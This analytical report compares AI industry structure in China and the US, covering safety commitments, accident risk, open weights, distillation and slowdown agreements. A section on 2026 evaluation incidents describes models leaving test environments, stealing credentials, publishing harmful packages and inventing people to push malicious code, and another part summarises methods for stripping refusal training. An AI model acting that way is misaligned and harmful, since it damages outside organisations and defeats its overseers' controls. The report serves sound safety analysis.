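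Anthropic originally committed to pausing whatever others did, but in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' actions. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own.

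Anthropic and OpenAI wrote clauses about their competitors' behaviour into their own rules, and these clauses are some of the best evidence so far that competition reduces safety at frontier developers. They do not show that either company has already released a model it would otherwise have held back, but they make it easier for both companies to do so later.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and four others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous technology slightly later, from developers who care less about safety. Polborn's model supports this, but in Gan's, each developer adds to the danger separately, so even one developer's pause helps. A company can also use the argument too freely, since it decides for itself whether its competitors are careful enough.

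Other checks inside the American companies are weaker than their frameworks suggest. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group that advises it on safety, and OpenAI disclosed that staff had used a model widely inside the company before outside testers finished their work. Reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release. No company in the index had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model would help someone cause serious harm. Employees apply some pressure. Thorbecke mentions reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

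None of the Chinese companies in the index had published a promise to pause. Even after the retreat, Anthropic and OpenAI have more detailed safety rules than any of them. But if an American company's promise depends on what its competitors do, and it counts Chinese developers among them, a Chinese company that publishes no safety framework gives it a reason to relax its own.

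## Do more developers mean more accidents?

Suppose each AI developer has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, whatever happens at the others. The chance that n developers all avoid one is 0.98ⁿ, so three developers have a 5.9% chance of at least one accident, and ten have an 18.3% chance. Nobody has measured the actual chance for each developer, but if it is small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of developers.

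If each developer had a 2% chance of an accident, America's five or so frontier developers would together have a 9.6% chance of at least one, and China's dozen or so would have a 21.5% chance. Each Chinese developer would have to cut its risk to 0.84% to match the American total. A country with more developers therefore needs each of them to be more careful to be equally safe, and Chinese companies have published less evidence of care than the American leaders.

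This calculation assumes that accidents are independent, that every developer can cause one, and that a new developer doesn't take resources from the others. The table shows what happens without each assumption.

| Assumption | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| Half of each developer's risk has a shared cause | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| All of the risk has a shared cause | 2.0% | 2.0% |
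| Only the three leaders can cause an accident | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Ten share the resources of three, and risk is proportional to resources | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Ten share the resources of three, and risk grows with their square root | 5.9% | 10.4% |

If developers share a cause of accidents, such as a flaw in a common training method, a year with no accidents is more likely, but the expected number of accidents among ten developers is still one every five years. If the whole risk is shared, all ten have their accident in the same year. That may be worse than ten separate accidents, because nobody can learn from the first one and there is no unaffected company to turn to.

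Limiting the danger to the frontier helps less than the table suggests, because the danger depends more on a model's abilities than on its rank. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in tests that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Followers will therefore soon be able to cause the accidents that only the leaders can cause today, although defenders will have had a few months to prepare.

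If ten developers share a fixed pool of resources, the total risk depends on how quickly each company's risk falls as its share shrinks. A company that runs a third as many experiments has roughly a third as many chances for one to go wrong. The risk of theft probably falls more slowly, since a thief needs only one copy of a model. If each share is too small to train a dangerous model, the total risk could fall to zero. This is more plausible in China because advanced chips are scarce there, but less so when provinces bring new money into the industry.

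### Wasted effort and second attempts

Economists have studied duplicated research mostly through models of patent races. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled companies that pay for research in advance and compete for a single prize, which goes to the first to succeed. The more a company spends, the higher its chance of a breakthrough at any moment. When another company joins, each one spends less because it is less likely to win, but the industry succeeds sooner. Each still spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores the loss to its rivals. With free entry, too many companies can join, each working on too small a scale.

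Two companies may both attempt a breakthrough even when the second attempt adds less value than it costs. Suppose a breakthrough is worth $300 million, and an attempt costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of success. If both companies try independently, and chance decides the winner when both succeed, each wins 37.5% of the time. Each expects to receive $112.5 million, more than the attempt costs, so both take part. But the second attempt raises the chance of a breakthrough only from 50% to 75%, so it adds $75 million in expected value but costs $100 million. If the breakthrough were worth $500 million to society as a whole, the second attempt would add $125 million, more than its cost.

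Loury's finding that each company spends less when rivals join depends on companies paying up front. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed in 1980 that if companies pay as they go and can stop once somebody wins, more rivals make each company spend more. AI developers do some of both, since they commit to data centres years ahead but can move chips between projects from week to week.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied research that lowers a company's own production costs in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980). New companies enter until none makes a profit, and each has to make the same improvements for itself. Suppose a 1% higher price reduces demand by 0.5%, and 1% more research reduces production costs by 0.2%. Their formulas then give an industry of twelve companies. Together they spend 15% more on research than would be efficient, yet their production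 costs are 60% higher than they could be, because each company spends only about a tenth of what one efficient programme would. (If demand is more sensitive to price, the industry can spend too little in total as well.)

Companies can also duplicate safety research, but they can avoid much of the waste by publishing their results. They lose little by doing so when the research doesn't help a rival build a stronger model. A second independent attempt at a safety technique is useful in case the first fails. Duplicated capability research is harder to justify because each additional attempt at a dangerous capability is another chance of an accident.

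### Are the models different enough?

Having several developers can make AI safer in two ways if their models differ. One company's model can check another's work and may detect faults the other misses. Customers can also switch to another model when one fails. Choi and colleagues warn that if hospitals or banks rely on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt many of them at once.

Developers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two American universities write the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if their faults were independent, and in two cases eight versions failed at once. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

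Language models seem to have this weakness too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

Chinese developers have further reasons to build similar models. They publish their designs and borrow freely from one another. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. They train on much of the same public text, and several have also trained on the outputs of the same American models. They must also satisfy the same content rules. Using different chips, such as Huawei's instead of Nvidia's, might protect them from a shared hardware fault, but would do little to make their models reason differently.

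A standard statistical formula shows how much less reliable a group of judges is when they make similar errors. If the errors of n equally good judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of their judgements is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are as reliable as 1.7 independent ones, twelve are as reliable as 1.8, and no number of judges can exceed two. The correlation among Chinese models is unknown, but unless it is quite low, going from five developers to twelve adds very little as a check. A faulty or stolen model can do damage however closely it resembles the others, so the extra developers may bring most of the extra risk but little of the benefit of diversity.

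### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several American developers had the same kind of accident, which lets us see how independent their risks were. Developers use "capture-the-flag" exercises to test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. The model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the same start-up, Irregular, for some of these tests. Some of Irregular's practice networks were connected to the internet without the developers' knowledge, and models from all four companies broke into the systems of real organisations.

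Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem mainly to one exercise, in which the fictional target had, by coincidence, the same name as a real website. In fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, a model left the practice network and targeted real systems. Irregular attributes all the later disclosures to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's.

That account is slightly too simple. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins during three different exercises. In the most serious one, Claude took user names, passwords and other data from the company whose name Irregular had happened to use. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. The third began when Claude could not reach its practice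 target and looked for others online. All three exercises had an open internet connection, which would have been dangerous whatever names Irregular had chosen.

The four companies had competing models and separate safety teams, but they shared a cause of failure because they all depended on one contractor's settings. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that top AI labs trusted to evaluate their most advanced systems. A few champions can have a single point of failure even when none of them controls the market, and a country with a dozen developers could have one too if they all hired the same tester.

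The number of accidents seems to depend on how much testing each company does, as well as on how many companies there are. Anthropic initially found six break-in runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company doing 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of at least one break-in. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs attacked the same target, but it supports the assumption that risk is roughly proportional to activity. If so, a few very large developers can have as many accidents as many small ones.

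An incident at UK AISI had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert harmful code into a real software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human reviewer rejected it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

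The other two actions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI (2026), the model used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. The accident arithmetic leaves out the chance that one developer's failure makes another's more likely. With five developers, there are 10 pairs of developers whose models can affect each other, and with twelve there are 66.

### Did the companies learn from one another?

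None of the four could have learned from a public warning about Irregular's networks, because the firm had fixed the networks before the first disclosure on 30 July. The earliest known break-in, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search missed the relevant records. If Anthropic had noticed the break-in in January and told Irregular, the contractor could have closed the connection before Google's model broke into three websites in May.

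Labs learned much faster once one of them had gone public. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate and more alarming incident, in which its models escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its records. It found three incidents within a day, published them within a week, and urged other labs to do the same. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

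This is some of the best evidence for having more than one developer. A lone developer could not have learned from a competitor's mistake, and Anthropic's break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer. This benefit depends on companies being open about their mistakes, though, and two or three such companies may be enough.

Not everyone learned the lesson in time. UK AISI began its tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, without monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. It later admitted it had been too slow to reconsider whether internet access was still an acceptable risk. News of the incidents did reach China, where the standards committee TC260 mentioned similar break-ins in its September framework.

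Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's changes. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment. It also asked its testers to cut internet access by default, check that each exercise has a solution, and state clearly which systems a model may attack. It learned from OpenAI's incident to strengthen the isolation of the test environment itself.

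Better containment solves only part of the problem. In July, Anthropic said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's behaviour. In September, after rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence, it concluded instead that its models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulation of the worst case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

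Other companies' models did not necessarily improve as well. In late September, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations are an imperfect guide, since a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Still, the companies seem to have shared lessons about containment quickly, while each has to solve the problem of reckless models largely on its own.

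### Few accidents or few reports?

All the developers that disclosed these break-ins are American, but Chinese models could have had similar accidents that were never made public. If ten Chinese developers had one accident each, and each accident had a 5% chance of being found and made public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 60%.

There are good reasons to expect fewer accident reports from China. Anthropic found its accidents by searching its records, and later extended the search to about 481 million records. Few Chinese companies could afford a search that large. The accidents also happened during tests for dangerous abilities, and Chinese companies have rarely published such tests. A company that skips these tests avoids accidents during them, but learns less about what its models might do elsewhere.

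The law helps little in either country. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. California's law on safety frameworks also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developers, so it probably did not cover the break-ins. The reports are also confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries.

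China's deadlines are shorter. Since November 2025 most network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, and providers of generative AI must report illegal content. The cybersecurity rules define a serious incident by criteria such as service failures, leaked data and financial losses, so they would not cover a case where a model quietly entered another company's system and did little damage. Chinese officials may well know about accidents that the public doesn't know about. That would help them regulate, but other developers could learn from these accidents only if officials shared the information.

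Much of the American record came from voluntary disclosure and the press. Irregular told the affected labs about the problem in late July, and Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Google's incident became public only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Chinese newspapers are less likely to expose such an incident.

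Even counts of public accidents depend on the method. Irregular counts one underlying issue, while Anthropic alone counts four incidents and seven runs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents through news reports and appears to have recorded Meta's break-in twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Comparing the two countries by the number of entries in such a database would mostly measure how much journalists write about each.

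The comparison would be fairer if outsiders searched the same kinds of records at companies in both countries. Anthropic has agreed to a similar search by METR, which can read its test records and question its staff for at least eight weeks. No law requires the company to allow this, and openness has drawbacks. Within days of Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter whether the company's safeguards were adequate. After the British incident, Anthropic kept its latest model out of UK AISI's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

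## Does many-firm competition spread dangerous capabilities faster?

After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic could pause tests and block its models from leaving their test environments. A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, because the copies run on other people's computers. The American leaders keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies publish most of theirs. So if criminals get a dangerous capability from a downloaded model, that model will probably be Chinese. It is less clear whether Chinese companies publish their models because there are so many developers in China.

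### Why companies give models away

A company loses little by publishing a model it could not have charged much for. For example, a start-up that would earn an extra $5 million a year by keeping a model closed would do better to publish it if it expected publicity and outside help worth $10 million. It would keep the model closed if the model led the world and could earn $500 million. A price war among similar models reduces what a closed model can earn, which makes publishing more attractive.

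Programmers who build products on a free model get used to it, and some later pay its developer to run it for them. They also find faults and make improved versions. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* says that a free release can also make an obscure laboratory known, though it may lose the laboratory money. Technicians at Moonshot told the article's author that their research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build. The marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

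Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other companies with the weights can serve such customers on their own hardware. Moonshot gives up some revenue, but more people use its model than its own chips could serve.

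The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve. It made open-source software a priority in its 2021 five-year plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* lists further benefits, including more demand for Chinese chips and the spread of Chinese technical standards in developing countries.

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Most of the other downloads were of models made by individuals, volunteer groups and developers in other countries. These shares are only a rough measure of use, since an automated system may download the same model many times, while a company that downloads it once may serve millions of people. They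 also predate Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 series.

A popular open model may not earn enough to pay for the next one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese companies are trying several ways to make money from open models, and that it is uncertain whether any of these will last.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let foreigners use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai could not have switched off GLM-5.2 in the same way, because it had already published the model.

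The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards when someone bypasses them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Refusal training is easy to undo because it works by adjusting a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reduced the refusal rate of the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 to about 1%, using a single graphics processor and less than $200. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found an even simpler method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In the 13 open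 models they studied, refusal depended on one pattern in the model's internal activity, and deleting that pattern from the weights largely stopped the refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts about dangerous biology, and the resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of text. Filtering is less promising for cyberattacks, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as to exploit it.

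Some developers have hardly tried to add safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety organisation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### How quickly do hacking skills spread?

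Testers measure the spread by counting the months between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model that performed as well.

| Tester | Open-weight models | Lag in cyber skills |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
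| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last row, from October 2026, appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag in that row is somewhat longer than the four months by which open models generally trail.

UK AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. In its long simulations, a model must combine many skills to take over a practice network. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this simulation as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had. UK AISI considers the long simulations weaker evidence of the lag because it ran few of them. They also contain no defenders trying to stop the attack.

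The shorter lag for GLM-5.2 does not prove that the gap is closing. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one should match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026.

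An open model can also be much cheaper to use. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulation cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with either Opus model, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model was weaker in these simulations, but many attackers need to succeed only once.

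Even a model several months behind can do harm. In another study, published in October, Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet delivered to users. Because a fix reveals where the flaw is, GLM-5.3 was able to turn fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders with early access to a strong closed model can use the months before open models catch up to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models have made it pointless to debate restricting Anthropic's most capable model. The delay is less useful to hospitals and small companies that rarely install updates, and it would help little against a biological weapon for which no defence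 exists.

### One publisher is enough

A capability stays contained only if every developer that has it chooses not to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each developer estimates, with some error, whether publishing would do more good than harm. The developer with the most favourable estimate publishes, even if all the others correctly judge that it should not.

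Having more developers can by itself spread dangerous capabilities faster, most clearly by making it more likely that at least one publishes a harmful model by mistake. Suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful, and each developer has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 58% with five developers and 88% with twelve. Extra developers would add less risk if they consulted one another or followed the same rules, because their decisions would be more similar.

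*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identifies seven Chinese developers with formidable systems: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Remler warns that their models spread through open weights and low prices, and wants governments to measure what the models can do instead of how far they trail American ones. That is sensible, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital is dangerous even if a better model exists.

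Remler used to work on AI policy at the State Department, and the report considers risks to American national security. It attributes the most serious risks to China's political system. That may be right for espionage and censorship, but a criminal can misuse downloaded weights regardless of the developer's government.

UK AISI's results suggest how much one publisher matters. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed in June 2026, the best open model UK AISI tested would have been DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was about as good at short tasks as a closed model from November 2025. The lag between closed and open models would then have been seven months instead of four. Three months is a useful delay, but Moonshot published Kimi K3 soon afterwards. When many companies compete, one that holds back a model delays the spread of its capabilities only until a rival publishes a comparable model.

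### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also spread a capability without meaning to, because rivals can distil its closed model. They send the model many questions, keep the best answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Rivals thus learn what good solutions look like without the expense of discovering them. Their model may not have the same safeguards, since they can leave every refusal out of the training data.

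On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique common throughout the industry and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

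The Chinese defence is right about the technique but does not address the dispute over permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. DeepSeek explicitly allowed distillation when it published R1 in 2025, so an American company that trained on R1's answers had DeepSeek's permission.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Such use could weaken American controls on chips.

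Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures fit the second view better. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's models were no worse. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and only with its own models. Distillation also needs a capable team and a lot of computing power. Companies worldwide can buy the same answers, but few have come as close to the frontier as the Chinese ones.

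Distillation is harder to stop when many companies attempt it. An American developer has to detect every attempt, and missing one can be enough for the capabilities to spread. If the company that succeeds then publishes its own model's weights, the others can learn from that model without using fake accounts or breaching Anthropic's terms. Open weights and distillation together therefore spread capabilities faster than either would alone.

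### The case for openness

Outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. They can look at its internal workings, repeat a developer's tests and check whether a reported fault is real. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. A university can use an open model to study how models deceive people without first training its own model or asking a company for permission to publish the results.

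玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, defends Chinese policy by arguing that openness lets many more institutions check models for danger, since training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer. This is true, but it supports giving testers access more than publishing models to everyone. Developers could let trusted researchers use the weights on secure computers. Few do, and those that do choose whom to admit.

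Open models also help defenders. Lawfare describes a company that used an open model on its own computers to respond to a cyberattack. The company did in hours what would usually have taken days, and it didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else. Lawfare concludes that the United States should not ban foreign open models outright.

Openness also limits the power of a few companies and governments. In June, an order from Washington led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for customers in every country. A business that had downloaded an open Chinese model could have kept using it, because open models can't be recalled once downloaded.

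Whether these benefits outweigh the danger depends on the capability. Most software companies gain from a cheap model that is good at programming, and its flaws are worth exposing. But a few more research papers would not justify publishing a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Publishing everything up to a certain level of danger, and nothing above it, would keep most of the benefits, but only if all the developers near that level agreed on the limit.

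### What if everyone published everything?

Openness could also slow the race itself. In Gan's model of competing labs, racing stops if every lab publishes every capability finding at once. The reasoning has two steps:

1. All labs now work from the same shared knowledge. Extra research at one lab brings the others forward as much as itself, so it cannot improve its odds of winning the prize. The contest disappears.
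2. With N labs, each lab's research moves the shared frontier by only 1/N as much as it would move a frontier of its own. The benefit of arriving earlier and the added danger both shrink by this factor. Each lab therefore weighs them in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and the hazard externality disappears too.

With three labs, full publication lowers the threshold for accepting a month's delay from 8.3% to 0.25%, which is also the threshold when the labs agree on a common pace.

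| Three labs | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Everything published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The probabilities are again illustrative.

Gan names three ways real releases fall short. Companies publish late, which gives them a head start. With the model's standard settings, being two weeks ahead would improve a lab's odds against a rival by only about 4%, but being a year ahead would multiply them by 2.5. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry again. Released weights reveal little about the training data or the failed experiments. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

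The foreign rivals matter most when comparing China and the United States. However openly Chinese developers share their work with one another, OpenAI and Anthropic can read their papers, study their weights and publish much less in return. The American companies therefore keep their lead and their reason to race. Openness in China might ease competition among Chinese companies over the methods they share, but it cannot produce Gan's result while the leading companies stay closed.

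Gan also counts only the danger that developers lose control of their AI. The 6% excludes the danger from people who deliberately misuse what the labs publish, and immediate publication would give those people the most help. Ending the race this way could still increase the total danger.

### Tighter releases in 2026

Chinese companies and officials became more cautious in the second half of 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In a staged release like this, people can first use the model only on computers the developer controls, so the developer can observe misuse and reconsider releasing the weights.

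Z.ai's two-week delay adds only about 7% to a lag of six or seven months, and people who download the weights can remove many of the safeguards it added during that time. The precedent may matter more than the delay, because Z.ai accepted that a model's abilities could be a reason to wait.

Moonshot went further. Concordia AI reported in late October that the company had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Users can undo this cheaply if Moonshot trained the model to refuse, but if it left the relevant skills out, they would have to teach the model themselves, which takes data, chips and expertise.

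On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting other powerful technologies would require a licence. Example thresholds in 玉渊谭天's explainer are more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or performance among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold.

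But the draft would barely restrict open models. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry aimed partly to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, while consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. Within ten days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and been cleared to take their models abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

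The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing model releases while making clear that it can stop them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* observes that officials had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. Officials learn through registration what a company plans to publish. They could use that information to stop a dangerous release, but approval is automatic, so nobody has to examine the model first.

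### Many rivals, or being behind?

American companies spread capabilities in the same way when it serves their interests. Meta alone, in a concentrated industry, put a capable model beyond anyone's control when it released Llama. Stanford HAI notes that several early Chinese laboratories built their models on Llama, and researchers linked to the Chinese military also adapted it. Meta replied that those researchers had broken its terms of use, but The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) remarks that Meta could never enforce those terms against an army.

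Capabilities can also spread without open weights or many developers, because knowing that an approach works makes it much easier to copy. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek's R1-Lite scored 52.5% on a test of advanced mathematics, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, according to The Diplomat.

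What a company publishes seems to depend heavily on what it could otherwise sell. OpenAI and Google have published weights for smaller models while keeping their best ones closed. In 2025, Alibaba likewise published most of its Qwen3 models but not the largest, Qwen3-Max. ByteDance, which can use its models in its own huge business, also mixes open and closed releases. Meta and Amazon published the weights of Llama 3.1 and Ergo, which trailed the best closed models by months in Raschka's comparison. Alibaba and ByteDance have as many domestic rivals as Moonshot, so the number of rivals cannot explain why they hold back more than Moonshot does.

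The number of companies still matters indirectly. A crowded market keeps prices low and leaves many companies without a model they can sell at a high price, and any one of them can release its model openly. If Chinese companies release models openly mainly because they are behind, they would probably keep more of them closed as they approach the frontier, however many companies there are. If they do so mainly because the market is crowded, they would probably continue even after one of them takes the lead.

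## Which arrangement is easier to slow down?

Developers can agree to slow AI down, or a government can order them to. Agreement should be easier with few developers, as in the United States, while orders should come more naturally where the state already steers the industry, as in China. Events in 2026 give some idea of how well each approach works.

### How many companies have to agree?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace. A similar announcement in China would have needed agreement from about a dozen companies, some with state investors.

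Keeping an agreement is harder than announcing one, and it gets harder as members are added, as the textbook model of a cartel in Jean Tirole's *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988) shows. N equal companies share a market, and each gets 1/N of all future profit as long as everyone complies. A company that cheats takes the whole market until the others find out, and competition then wipes out everyone's profit. Cheating pays if more than 1/N of the present value of all future profit comes in before the others find out.

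The table applies this to a slowdown. It shows how long a breach could stay hidden before cheating became worthwhile.

| Value today of $1 of next year's profit | Five companies | Twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 25 months | 10 months |
| 50 cents | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |

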